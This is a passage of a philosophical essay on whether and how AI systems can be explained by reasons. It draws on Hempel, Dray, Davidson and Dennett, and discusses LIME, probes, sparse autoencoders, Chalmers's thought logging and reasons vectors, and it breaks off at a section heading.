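Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to show, from general laws and the earlier circumstances, that it was to be expected. Dray's two lines don't meet that standard, because both could be true of a man who stayed in Gaul. They show that crossing was reasonable, but people often fail to do what is reasonable. Hempel proposed adding that Caesar was a rational agent at the time, and that rational agents in such a situation will, at least very probably, do the appropriate thing. The crossing then follows, but a general claim about how rational agents behave now explains it.

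Dray replied that a principle of action is not a law. If one stone fell upwards, we would have to revise the law of gravity, but a general who lost his nerve would not refute the claim that crossing was the thing to do. The historian wants to see the point of the action from the agent's side, and even a true law of behaviour may not show her that.

Dray is right about what historians often want, but his reply does not deal with an agent who had two good reasons and acted on only one. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Caesar says he crossed partly for the tribunes' sake. Their flight gave him a respectable reason, and he may well have believed in it. But if he would have crossed even with the tribunes safe in Rome, and would not have crossed without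 the threat to himself, then their rights did not move him. Davidson concluded that the reason for which someone acts is one of the causes of the action. This causal role distinguishes a motivating reason from a consideration that merely favours the action.

In *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1948), Theodore Abel objects that imagining someone's point of view can't establish why they acted. He describes a neighbour who gets up from his desk on a cold day, chops some wood and lights a fire. We immediately conclude that he felt cold. According to Abel, we reach this conclusion by imagining how the cold affected him and applying a rule of thumb from our own lives, that people who feel cold try to get warm. This relieves our puzzlement and is a good source of hunches, but it shows only that the connection is possible. The neighbour may have been expecting guests, and we need another kind of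 evidence to find out.

This is a strong objection to a historian who stops investigating once an action makes sense to her, but not to Weber, who had said much the same about plausible hypotheses. It also doesn't challenge direct understanding, because Abel already relies on such understanding when he describes the neighbour as lighting a fire rather than moving his arms near some wood.

### Watts against Turco and Zuckerman

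Watts (2014) argues in *Common sense and sociological explanations* that sociologists claim to give causes but in practice often accept an explanation because it makes sense. When we want to know why someone did something, we imagine being that person. This works well enough in everyday life, because we know the people and the situations and quickly find out when we are wrong. Sociologists use the same method on strangers and whole societies, where they get no such correction.

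Watts gives three reasons why an explanation that makes sense may fail to be causal. One is the frame problem, which is that nobody knows in advance which details of a situation matter, and we imagine them without noticing. In one experiment, shoppers bought more German wine when the shop played German music, but few would have mentioned the music if asked why they chose the bottle. A historian who imagines herself in Caesar's place at the Rubicon fills in or leaves out details such as his health and his last conversation, without knowing whether they mattered.

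The indeterminacy problem arises with groups, and Watts takes it from Mark Granovetter's model of a riot. Suppose a hundred soldiers are at the river, and each will cross once a certain number of others have. One man needs nobody, the next needs one other, the next two, and so on up to ninety-nine. All hundred cross. If the man who needed one other needs two instead, the first man crosses alone and the rest stay. An observer would probably say that the first group was loyal and the second was not, although the two are identical except for one slightly more cautious man.

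The outcome problem is that we describe actions using knowledge of what happened later. "Caesar began the war that ended the Republic" describes what he did in January 49 BC, but nobody could have described it that way at the time. An explanation of why he "ended the Republic" may therefore credit him with a purpose he never had.

As a remedy, Watts proposes testing explanations by prediction, in a broad sense. A researcher forms an explanation from some cases, uses it to predict another case of the same kind, and checks whether the prediction holds. The prediction can be probabilistic, and the new case can be in the past, as long as it wasn't used to form the explanation. Watts follows Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in holding that empathetic understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for scientific validity. He expects the explanations that survive testing to be less satisfying than the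 ones sociologists are used to.

Turco and Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, reply that Watts has shown only that making sense is not sufficient, and that it may still help researchers find causes. Their best evidence comes from experiments. Psychologists had found that people favour members of their own group even when the group is arbitrary, such as those who prefer Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's. This looked like a tendency with no reason behind it. Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues considered the situation from the participants' side. The groups were almost the only thing that everyone knew everyone else knew, so a participant could reasonably guess that others would cooperate along those lines, and could worry about her reputation if she didn't. If so, the favouritism should disappear when each participant knows her own group but membership is not common knowledge, and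 the experimenters found that it did.

Turco and Zuckerman also describe Harel Shapira's study of the Minutemen, volunteers who patrolled the border between the United States and Mexico. The men talked of immigration and terrorism, but they kept coming back even though they rarely saw an immigrant. Shapira, who camped with them, went beyond their own account and concluded that they were mostly veterans who missed being soldiers. Turco and Zuckerman predict from this that movements will recruit more veterans if their activities resemble army life, but they do not report a test. The study therefore supports the claim that understanding leads to causes less strongly than the experiments do.

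In his reply, Watts accepts that Verstehen is indispensable for thinking up explanations and denies only that it can validate them. If two explanations predict equally well, he would choose the one that is easier to interpret. He also points out a mistake that his critics, Turco and Zuckerman, made by using Verstehen to validate a claim. They had claimed that imagining the people involved shows that contributing to a public good does not lose its appeal when many others contribute. Watts and a colleague had published a mathematical analysis showing that it can, depending on how the good is produced.

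Watts goes too far, however, when he turns to unique events. His example is the success of the Beatles. A historian may attribute it to the band's background in Liverpool or to the mood of America after Kennedy's assassination, but since nobody can observe a world without those things, Watts says that the explanation "cannot be causal". The Beatles' success had causes whether or not anyone can establish them, so it would be safer to say that nobody can check the explanation by observing such a world.

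A historian can also test her explanation of a single case against evidence she did not use to form it. Suppose she has inferred from the crossing alone that Caesar feared losing his immunity. She should then expect him to have bargained above all for protection. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, he had offered to give up most of his legions if he could keep two of them and a province until he was elected consul, which would have protected him. The offer gives her explanation modest support beyond its plausibility, though Caesar may have made it knowing that his enemies would refuse.

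### Beliefs that seem irrational

All of these methods assume that the historian can recognise a good reason when she finds one. Suetonius also says that a huge figure appeared by the river, seized a trumpet and crossed the river blowing it, and that Caesar told his men to follow the signs of the gods. Few historians believe the story. But if Caesar did see an omen and crossed because of it, the historian would have to decide whether she had found his reasoning or a breakdown in it.

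Anthropologists and philosophers disagreed about a similar case, the Azande of Central Africa. The Azande consulted an oracle by poisoning a chicken and seeing whether it died. They also believed that witchcraft passes from father to son, which implies that if one man is proven a witch, all his male relatives on his father's side are witches too, but they did not draw this conclusion. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), Peter Winch argued that it is a mistake to treat such practices as failed science. He held that what counts as a reason depends on the way of life in which people give it, and that a European who presses the contradiction is asking a question that has no place in Zande life. On this view, a historian could reconstruct Caesar's reasoning in full if she knew how Romans used omens, learned their standards, and did not correct those standards by her own.

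Steven Lukes objected in *Some Problems about Rationality* (1967) that some standards of rationality must hold in every society, although others vary with context. If a people had no concept of contradiction, or of a statement being true of the world, we could not work out what they believed. Lukes could therefore accept that the omen gave Caesar a reason by Roman standards and still say that the belief behind it was false.

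The more freely an interpreter adopts the agent's standards, the harder it becomes to find the agent irrational. Almost any behaviour can look rational if the interpreter attributes enough extra beliefs to the agent. Weber warned of this when he wrote that experience confirms the danger of rationalistic interpretations where they are out of place. Some behaviour has a cause but no reason, as would be true of Caesar's march if a fever had caused it.

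Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, extend the dispute to language models, which can be impressive one moment and behave absurdly the next. They argue for the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed to explain strange behaviour in other cultures. Roughly, such an approach allows several kinds of explanation, and the choice among them depends on what the explanation is for. They contend that this helps us see when it is right to call a model's behaviour irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

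Earlier language models often miscounted the letters in a common word, and this well-known mistake shows how the choice might go. One explanation is that the model believed the word had two r's and answered accordingly. This makes the answer reasonable but doesn't help us predict what the model will do with other words. Another explanation is that the model receives words as tokens rather than strings of letters. This doesn't give the model a reason for its answer, but it leads us to expect similar mistakes with other words, and fewer of them when the user puts spaces between the letters. The second explanation is better by Watts's test. The first also assumes that the model has beliefs, which many philosophers deny.

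## Whether a neural network has reasons to reconstruct

Historians disagree about why Caesar crossed the Rubicon, but they all assume that he had reasons. We can't assume the same of a neural network. If networks have no reasons, then on the reasons view there is nothing to reconstruct.

In *Deflationary Pluralism about Motivating Reasons*, Fogal distinguishes three kinds of reason. Motivating reasons move someone to do or believe something. Normative reasons count in favour of doing or believing something, even if they move nobody. Explanatory reasons explain why something is the case, as rust explains why a bridge fell. Everything a network outputs has explanatory reasons, because its arithmetic produced it, and there may be normative reasons too, such as an applicant's debts as a reason to refuse a loan, so the dispute is about whether networks have motivating reasons.

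Fogal also argues that the motivating reasons people cite only represent a larger body of information, and that this larger body is what really explains the action. "She went into law because it pays well" explains her choice only if she wants money, expects to pass the exams, and so on. So an account of a network's reasons would not be defective just because it mentioned only one or two factors.

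### When a cause is a reason

Davidson held that reasons are causes, but he also saw that a desire and a belief can cause what someone does without being their reason for doing it. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, and they count in favour of letting go, but he did not let go for that reason. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly how a desire and a belief must cause an action to be the reason for it.

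Paul Boghossian's *What Is Inference?* (2014) proposes a requirement for reasoning that philosophers call the taking condition. A person infers a conclusion from premises only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason. Suppose a man believes that it has rained, and a bump on the head then makes him believe that the streets are wet. He hasn't inferred the second belief from the first, because the bump caused it.

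It is hard to say what "taking" is. Suppose it is a further belief, that rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet. The thinker must then get from this belief and the first one to her conclusion. That step looks like another inference, which needs another taking, and so on without end. Boghossian compared taking to following a rule, and suspected that nobody could analyse rule-following any further. Other philosophers find the condition too demanding, because small children seem to draw conclusions without any view about what supports what.

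The lender's one-neuron network does not meet the condition. Its only connection between capital letters and refusal is a weight of 3. If having that weight were enough for the network to take capitals to count against an applicant, then a kitchen scale would also take the flour to support its reading, and the condition would no longer separate reasoning from any other causal sequence.

Daniel Dennett's account does not require an inner act of taking. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), rely on what its parts are for (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system, and there is no deeper fact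 about whether it really has beliefs. In his favourite example, someone playing against a chess computer knows nothing about its program but can still expect it to save its queen, because it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules.

The intentional stance doesn't help us with the caps-lock network. We could say the network believes that people who type in capitals don't repay, but the sum gives the same predictions more simply. Attributing that belief to the network could also mislead us into expecting its output to depend on whether the applicant's covering letter was in capitals.

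Things are different for an agent, a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching websites and making payments. Suppose a traveller tells an agent that she must be in Vienna by nine for a meeting and wants to spend little, and it books the night train. We would expect the agent to book a cheap early flight if the train had cost twice as much, or a morning coach if the meeting had been in the afternoon. Nobody could make these predictions from the weights. By Dennett's standard, the agent has beliefs and goals to the extent that such predictions come true, although more than one set of beliefs and goals may fit the same bookings.

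### Explanations that track behaviour

*Explaining machine learning decisions* (Zerilli 2022) uses Dennett's theory to defend the explanations that existing tools give of networks. One such tool, LIME, varies the input slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a much simpler model to the results. If a medical network diagnoses flu, LIME may list the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis. Critics object that such an explanation doesn't describe how the network computed its answer.

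Zerilli considers only explanations meant to show whether a decision was justified. He argues that such an explanation is often good enough if it is in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to them, and tracks the system's behaviour. According to Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Zerilli takes tracking to mean that the explanation lets us predict outputs from inputs significantly better than chance, and at least as well as people's explanations predict their own decisions. When a judge says that she gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful, we accept her explanation without asking how her brain produced the decision.

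Predicting better than chance is a weak requirement. Suppose 100 people apply to the caps-lock lender, and 40 of them type in capitals. Thirty-five of those 40 have high debts. So do ten of the other 60, though none of those ten owes enough to be refused for debt alone. The network refuses only the 40 who typed in capitals. Someone who believed the lender's letter would expect the network to refuse the 45 with high debts, and would be right about 85 of the 100 applicants. Guessing that everybody gets a loan would be right about only 60. The letter therefore predicts the decisions fairly well, even though it is unfaithful.

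Zerilli could reply that the explanation must also predict what happens on unusual inputs, such as a form in capitals from someone with no debts. That requirement would rule out the letter, but it would also bring his test much closer to the interventions that holders of the algorithmic view ask for. He also accepts that some cases need deeper explanations than the intentional stance provides.

Evidence supports his comparison with people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, an earlier paper by Zerilli and colleagues, argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In one experiment that philosophers often cite in this debate, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly switched the photographs and asked the participants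 to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Peters replies that people's explanations also shape what they do afterwards. When participants later saw the same two faces, they tended to choose the one they had given reasons for, rather than the one they originally picked. In another study, experimenters misled people about which side of a political question they had taken. Many defended the side they hadn't taken, and their opinions were still changed a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. Peters thinks that someone who states a reason commits herself to acting on it, and that other people criticise her if she doesn't. A manager who rejects one applicant for lack of experience will have to explain herself if she hires an equally inexperienced one the next day.

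By contrast, an explanation from a tool like LIME has no effect on the network it explains. Peters imagines a system that predicts which former prisoners will reoffend. The system relies on ethnicity, but the explanation mentions age, which is correlated with ethnicity. That explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it, whereas a human official who said "age" might begin to decide by age.

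This difference affects how far we can trust an explanation as a guide to future decisions. It matters less for reconstruction, because the participant who praised the wrong photograph was still mistaken about her first choice, however consistently she chose afterwards. Peters accepts that a commitment cannot change what caused a past decision. He does not object to every use of reasons in explaining AI, and argues in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons for the outputs of opaque systems. Such reasons might justify an output even if they were not the system's own.

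His argument applies fully to an image classifier with a separate explanation tool, but only partly to agents. When a language model writes that it will choose the train because the traveller wants to save money, those words become part of the input for what it writes next, so a stated reason can affect what the agent does. This is weaker than a commitment, because the agent does not face the criticism that keeps a manager consistent, and the effect may disappear when the conversation ends unless the developers have the agent store its reasons and reread them. To test how closely agents follow the human pattern, one could have an agent defend a choice it didn't make and then give it the same choice again, both in the same conversation and in a new one.

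### Responsibility for a decision

In 2022, Kevin Baum and his colleagues argued that reason explanations are needed so that somebody can be held responsible. In their example, a company uses a system to rank job applicants, and it ranks April, a black woman, last because of her race and sex. If the system makes the decision alone, April may have nobody she can fairly blame, since the developers and the buyers may have been unable to foresee this result. Baum and his colleagues therefore want a person, such as the personnel manager Herbert, to make the final decision. But Herbert can be responsible only if he knows enough about what he is doing, and he can't tell from a bare ranking whether following it would wrong April.

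Herbert most clearly needs reasons when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he thinks April is the best candidate. If he learns which considerations counted against her, he can weigh them against his own. Otherwise he has to defer to the system or overrule it without knowing what he may have missed.

This shows why Herbert wants reasons, but not that the system has any. He could weigh the ranking just as well with a faithful causal account, such as "it ranked her last because of a two-year gap in her employment", and his own judgement about whether a gap is a good ground. Giving him a respectable reason that played no part in the ranking would make things worse, because he would accept responsibility for a decision he had misunderstood. The argument applies to any system that advises a person, whether classifier or language model. It applies less easily to an agent that takes hundreds of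 actions in an afternoon, since nobody makes a final decision about each one.

### Keeping a log of a system's attitudes

A more ambitious proposal is to look for beliefs and goals inside the network. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Knowing which concepts are active doesn't show which proposition the system represents, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a certain group is often refused loans is different from having this as a goal.

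Chalmers calls the central task thought logging. A thought logger would take the facts about a network's computation, and perhaps about its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. His own sample log is for a chess program. It contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move itself. For the travel agent, a log might read:

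1. Goal: the traveller is in Vienna by nine.
2. Goal: the journey costs little.
3. Judgement (confidence 0.95): the night train arrives at eight.
4. Judgement (confidence 0.9): nothing cheaper arrives by nine.
5. Intention: to book the night train.

Chalmers would ideally add reason logging and mechanism logging. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it, so line 5 would link to the four lines above it. Mechanism logging would identify the part of the network responsible for each line. A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes the train arrives at eight arguably also believes that the train arrives at eight or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without limit. One could restrict the log to occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time and which a network would encode in its activations. This would leave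 out dispositional attitudes, such as a belief that a person keeps while asleep, which a network would encode in its weights.

Filling in the log requires a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two ideas in most such theories, information and use. In terms of information, a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are present. In terms of use, it represents cats if it makes the system behave in ways directed at cats. He thinks a complete theory probably needs both, and he judges current methods partly by which they rely on.

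Probes rely mainly on information. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's activations. Researchers used probes to read which squares held black or white pieces from the activations of a network that plays the board game Othello. When they changed the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network's moves became better suited to a board with a white piece there, which adds evidence that the network uses this information. Chalmers considers this a good case for a belief-like attitude, but standard probes can't produce a complete log. Each proposition needs its own probe, so probes won't find anything the researchers hadn't thought of. To train a probe, researchers must already know whether the proposition is true, which is easy on a game board and hard elsewhere. It is also unclear how to build a probe for goals.

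Sparse autoencoders are better at finding things nobody was looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a much longer list in which almost every number is zero. Anthropic used one with 34 million units on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about a hundred units were active at a time. One unit was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Chalmers thinks this method could produce a log of concepts. The log would not show how the concepts combine into propositions, or whether the system believes those propositions or wants them to be true. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting, which Chalmers calls somewhat questionable.

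Chain of thought consists of sentences and may include goals and degrees of confidence, so in the best case it would already be a thought log. But Chalmers points out that it is often unfaithful, probably leaves out important attitudes, and is available only for systems that use it. He concludes that no broad and reliable technique exists yet, and expects the programme to take decades.

Reason logging also has a philosophical difficulty. A link records that an earlier attitude played a substantial role in forming a later one or in producing an action. The climber's belief that letting go would rid him of the weight played such a role in his letting go, so a log could contain that link even though he did not act for that reason. To exclude such cases, the log would have to record whether the attitude had its effect in the right way, and Davidson could not specify what the right way is.

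Another objection comes from an online discussion of Chalmers's paper. One network might store the fact that p and work out "p or q" when asked, while another might store "p or q" separately and look it up. The log would list the same dispositional belief for both, yet they may behave differently in new situations. Chalmers reports an example of this kind of difference. Researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome. Someone who read the log entry "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would expect the model to do both.

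Mechanism logging would record such differences, so the objection applies only to a log of attitudes alone. But a researcher predicting the model's answers about Rome would then rely on the logged mechanisms, not the attitudes. Chalmers can accept this, because he grants that algorithmic explanations often predict better and claims only that attitudes are easier to follow and capture generalisations that are hard to see in the algorithm. The objection matters most for language models, which store many facts that they can combine. It matters less for an image classifier that only sorts pictures of dogs by breed, because there are fewer beliefs to confuse.

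### Reasons vectors

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) present their method as a first step towards Chalmers's goal. They treat each neuron as a reason for some propositions and against others, and they calculate how strongly it counts for or against each one.

The first step is to choose a set of situations, such as 1,024 images with their correct labels. A proposition is then a subset of the situations, so "the image shows a 3" is the set of images labelled 3. The neuron's reasons vector, r, lists its activation in each situation. Next, one assigns a probability b(w) to each situation w, usually the same for all, and lets the neuron revise these probabilities. The new probability of a proposition A is

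b_new(A) = (sum of e^r(w) · b(w) over the situations in A) / (the same sum over all situations)

Situations in which the neuron is more active therefore become more probable. The strength with which the neuron supports A is half the logarithm of the change in the odds:

strength = ½ · log(new odds of A / old odds of A)

A neuron supports A if its strength is positive and counts against A if its strength is negative. To interpret a group of neurons, one adds up their vectors.

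The caps-lock neuron is an easy example. Suppose four applicants have debts of either 0.6 or 0.2 of their income, and typed either everything or nothing in capitals.

| Applicant | Debt | Capitals | Activation | e^activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.6 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The odds that the form is in capitals start even and rise to about 20 to 1 after the revision, which is a strength of 1.5. The odds that the applicant has the higher debt rise only to about 1.5 to 1, a strength of 0.2. This correctly shows that the neuron has much more to do with capitals than with debt. But if the set contains only applicants 1 and 4, the neuron supports both propositions with a strength of 1.7, because everyone there who types in capitals also has the higher debt. The result depends on which situations the researcher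 chooses, and if factors are correlated across those situations, an irrelevant one can look like a reason.

Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore check their results by intervention. In one experiment, they used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They computed reasons vectors from 1,024 sentences and found which numbers inside the model most strongly supported the proposition that the sentence was one of the 25 most positive. They then tested the model on 500 other sentences, and it judged 91.2 per cent of them correctly. Whenever it had correctly judged a sentence positive, they changed ten numbers in the last layer. They set the five that most supported positivity to m − 5a, where a is the current value and m the average one, and the five that counted most against it to their averages. The verdict changed to negative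 in 97.9 per cent of cases. A similar change reversed 98.6 per cent of the correct negative verdicts.

These numbers evidently affect the verdict. But they are in the last layer, just before the output, so they may represent only the verdict and not the considerations that led to it. The changes were also large, and it would help to know how often equally large changes to ten other numbers reverse the verdict.

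Even with better controls, the calculation would not show that a network has motivating reasons. When a thermometer reads 30 degrees, it gives me a reason to believe that the day is hot, and one could calculate a reasons vector for it from its readings on different days, but the thermometer doesn't believe anything for a reason. Similarly, a neuron's activation may give an observer good evidence that the picture shows a 3, but this doesn't settle whether the network has that reason. The same is true of classifiers and language models.

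### Two theories of reason explanation

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) replies to Zerilli and to Baum and his colleagues. He divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits explainable AI.

According to causal and dispositional theories, a reason explanation identifies states of the decision-maker that produced the decision or disposed her to make it. These states must include a normative attitude, roughly that the consideration counts in favour of the decision. This requirement is close to the taking condition. Graff argues that it is unclear how the states of an opaque model could ground such an attitude. For example, LIME may trace a classifier's label "acoustic guitar" to the fretboard in the picture. This identifies a cause of the label, but gives no grounds for thinking that anything in the classifier treats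 fretboards as evidence of guitars rather than merely responding to them.

According to interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows why the decision seemed good to the decision-maker, which is what Dray wanted from an explanation of Caesar's decision. Graff draws two requirements from this. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision seemed good, and we must be able to assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. If a person sorting pictures mentions the fretboard, we can ask why it matters, and she may say that violins don't have frets and she was trying to separate them from guitars. LIME provides no such answer, and the classifier has no evident concern with keeping guitars and violins apart.

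Graff concludes that causal explanations describe these tools better, and that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the systems too heavily. Both conclusions seem right for image classifiers. Chalmers could reply that even a thermostat has a goal in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind. But a system can have such a goal without taking one thing to count in favour of another, so having the goal doesn't meet Graff's first requirement.

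For agents built on language models, the interpretative half of his argument is weaker. If we ask why the agent cared about arriving by nine, we can sensibly answer that the traveller's meeting starts at half past. We can check this by moving the meeting and seeing whether the agent books a later train, so we don't have to rely on the agent's own account, which may be inaccurate. Even if the concern with being on time belongs to the traveller and not to the agent, the agent may still have reasons for booking the train, just as a human secretary does when she acts on her employer's concerns.

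Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, defend the similar but more general conclusion that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. But working well can't be enough to show that a system has reasons, since a pocket calculator works well too. The travel agent's bookings are better evidence, because they change appropriately when the prices, the timetable or the traveller's wishes change.

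The causal half of Graff's argument is harder to settle for agents, because sensible bookings don't show what produced them. Researchers could look for an internal state that is present when a model treats a statement as support for a conclusion and absent when it merely repeats the statement. If removing that state stopped the model from drawing the conclusion but left its representation of the premises intact, the model would have something that plays the role of taking in Boghossian's account. A philosopher who thinks taking requires consciousness would still not be satisfied, but she would have to say what consciousness adds to the explanation of why the agent booked the train.

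## The view that prediction and control are enough

A traveller who uses an AI booking agent needs to know what it will book if her meeting moves, and how to stop it from choosing the overnight coach. She doesn't need to settle whether it has reasons. People who put prediction and control first would call an account adequate if it told her what she needs to know, whether or not it matched the steps the network went through. Some of them add that researchers shouldn't aim for a full reconstruction. That is a claim about how researchers should spend their time, and one can accept it while still thinking that a full reconstruction would be the better account if anyone had one.

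### Understanding as successful use

Philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be true. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that nobody can meet this condition for the individual decisions of an opaque network. He proposes that we stop looking for true explanations and instead ask what helps people understand the network.

In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, he ties understanding to successful use. People show that they understand a system when they can say what it would have done in other circumstances, or can repair it, improve it or game it. An applicant who turns off caps lock before filling in the lender's form shows some understanding of the lender's network. We can test her understanding by what she does, without guessing at her thoughts. The standard also varies with the setting, so a doctor who uses a diagnostic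 network need not understand it as its engineers do.

Páez favours surrogate models, which are simpler models whose outputs are close to the network's for most inputs. If the surrogate is a short decision tree, a user can follow the branches that her case did not take and see what would have changed the result. The tree is false as a description of the network, but Páez calls such models "true enough", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

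Páez requires more than the ability to get the right output. A tool may tell a loan applicant that she would have been approved with a higher income. Páez objects that she then knows how to change the decision but not why it would change, because she doesn't see how the factors depend on one another. Existing tools also do badly by his standard. In one experiment he cites, maps of the important regions of a picture did very little to help people predict the network's output for new pictures. In another, people who saw a system's rules became better at identifying the factor behind its advice, but no better at predicting its advice in new situations.

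His argument against true explanations is less convincing. He says that nobody can verify the values inside a network, because many settings of the weights would predict equally well. This shows only that the training data don't determine the weights. A trained network has one particular setting, which anyone with the file can read. But the case for judging understanding by use doesn't depend on this argument.

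### When a false model becomes an error

Tools such as LIME face what Will Fleisher calls the rationalization objection. LIME produces a simple model that computes something quite different from the network and sometimes gives a different output, so critics say it can only rationalize the network's decisions. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts both facts but denies that they rule out real understanding, since scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false.

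His first example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as though they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. A longer formula, the van der Waals equation, corrects for this and is accurate in more conditions, but a pupil who learns only the simple law still comes to understand something about gases. His other example concerns vampire bats, which feed neighbours that have failed to find blood. Biologists explain this with a model in which the population is infinite and the bats reproduce asexually. Both assumptions are wildly false, but they remove the effects of chance and make it easier to see that sharing pays in the long run.

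Fleisher gives three signs that a false model is an idealisation rather than a mistake. The model is simple enough to follow. It sets some factors to zero to show the user that they make no important difference. It also leaves out factors that do make a difference, so that one pattern stands out. He admits that these signs are not conclusive, because anybody can invent a simple falsehood. The model must therefore also predict well.

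The caps-lock network shows the difference between a harmless simplification and a misleading one. Suppose every form is either all in capitals or has none. The account "it refuses forms in capitals" ignores debt, but is right about everyone who owes less than two and a half times her income. Like the gas law, it is false but harmless within known limits. The lender's letter, which ignores capitals instead, is also simple, and it predicted 85 decisions out of 100 in the earlier example. The lender might say he left out the capitals to bring out the role of debt, as the biologists left out sex. But the applicant wants to know how to get a loan, and paying off her debts won't get her one because the network will still refuse a form in capitals.

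Fleisher holds that the interests of the people affected determine which patterns an explanation should bring out. If so, an idealisation becomes an error when it omits something that would change the answer to their question. But one can't tell whether an omission is harmless without knowing something about the network beyond the simplified model. Physicists can check their idealisation by measuring the gas, but someone who has only LIME's output often has nothing to compare it with. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and a similar tool, SHAP, can give different results for which features mattered most. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, also defends approximate explanations, provided that scientists state their limits and test them, but cites a proof that tools like SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. This does not refute Fleisher's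 argument, because he claims only that nothing in principle prevents such tools from giving understanding.

### Starting from behaviour

Fleisher's simplified models are still models of the network. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a language model is the right way to start. They criticise finding an internal state and checking it against a list of features of belief, desire or intention. They think the methods are too fragile to show which of these states, if any, a model has.

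Their evidence about belief comes from probes that use a model's activations to classify statements as true or false. Other researchers found that one such probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing a negation. Later probes did better, though one team concluded that models have two "truth directions" in their activations, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

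Even a probe that classified every sentence correctly might not have found beliefs. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A barrister may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief should depend on the evidence, so to tell them apart we would have to change the stakes and see what she does. A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false doesn't show what would happen if the stakes changed.

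The third case concerns intention. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find features for the word that will end the line before Claude writes it. They also find that a rival rhyme influences the line. The philosopher who analysed this result took it as a sign that the model is not committed to its choice in the way a person with an intention is. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan in mind and let it affect how they carry out their first plan. The internal finding is consistent with both interpretations.

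They also use an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark with an electric field, and when they meet, they change their signals to avoid jamming each other. Researchers studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only when they watched fish catching prey. By applying these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

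Friedman and Duede give two examples of what one can learn from a language model's behaviour alone. In one study, passages in which models made things up were measurably more like stories, so a story-like answer may deserve extra checking. In another, researchers asked models for their opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. Both the stated opinions and the choices shifted after the models debated the subject or merely read about it.

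These cases show that internal evidence alone has not settled what a model believes or intends, but they don't rule out a contribution from internal methods. Testing on new sentences exposed the faulty probe, and better probes followed. Researchers could also vary the stakes while reading the activations. The fish led to the discovery of a mechanism. Friedman and Duede accept much of this and want to include internal tools in a programme that begins with behaviour. They also concede that a model's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, so they recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

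### The turn to concrete tasks

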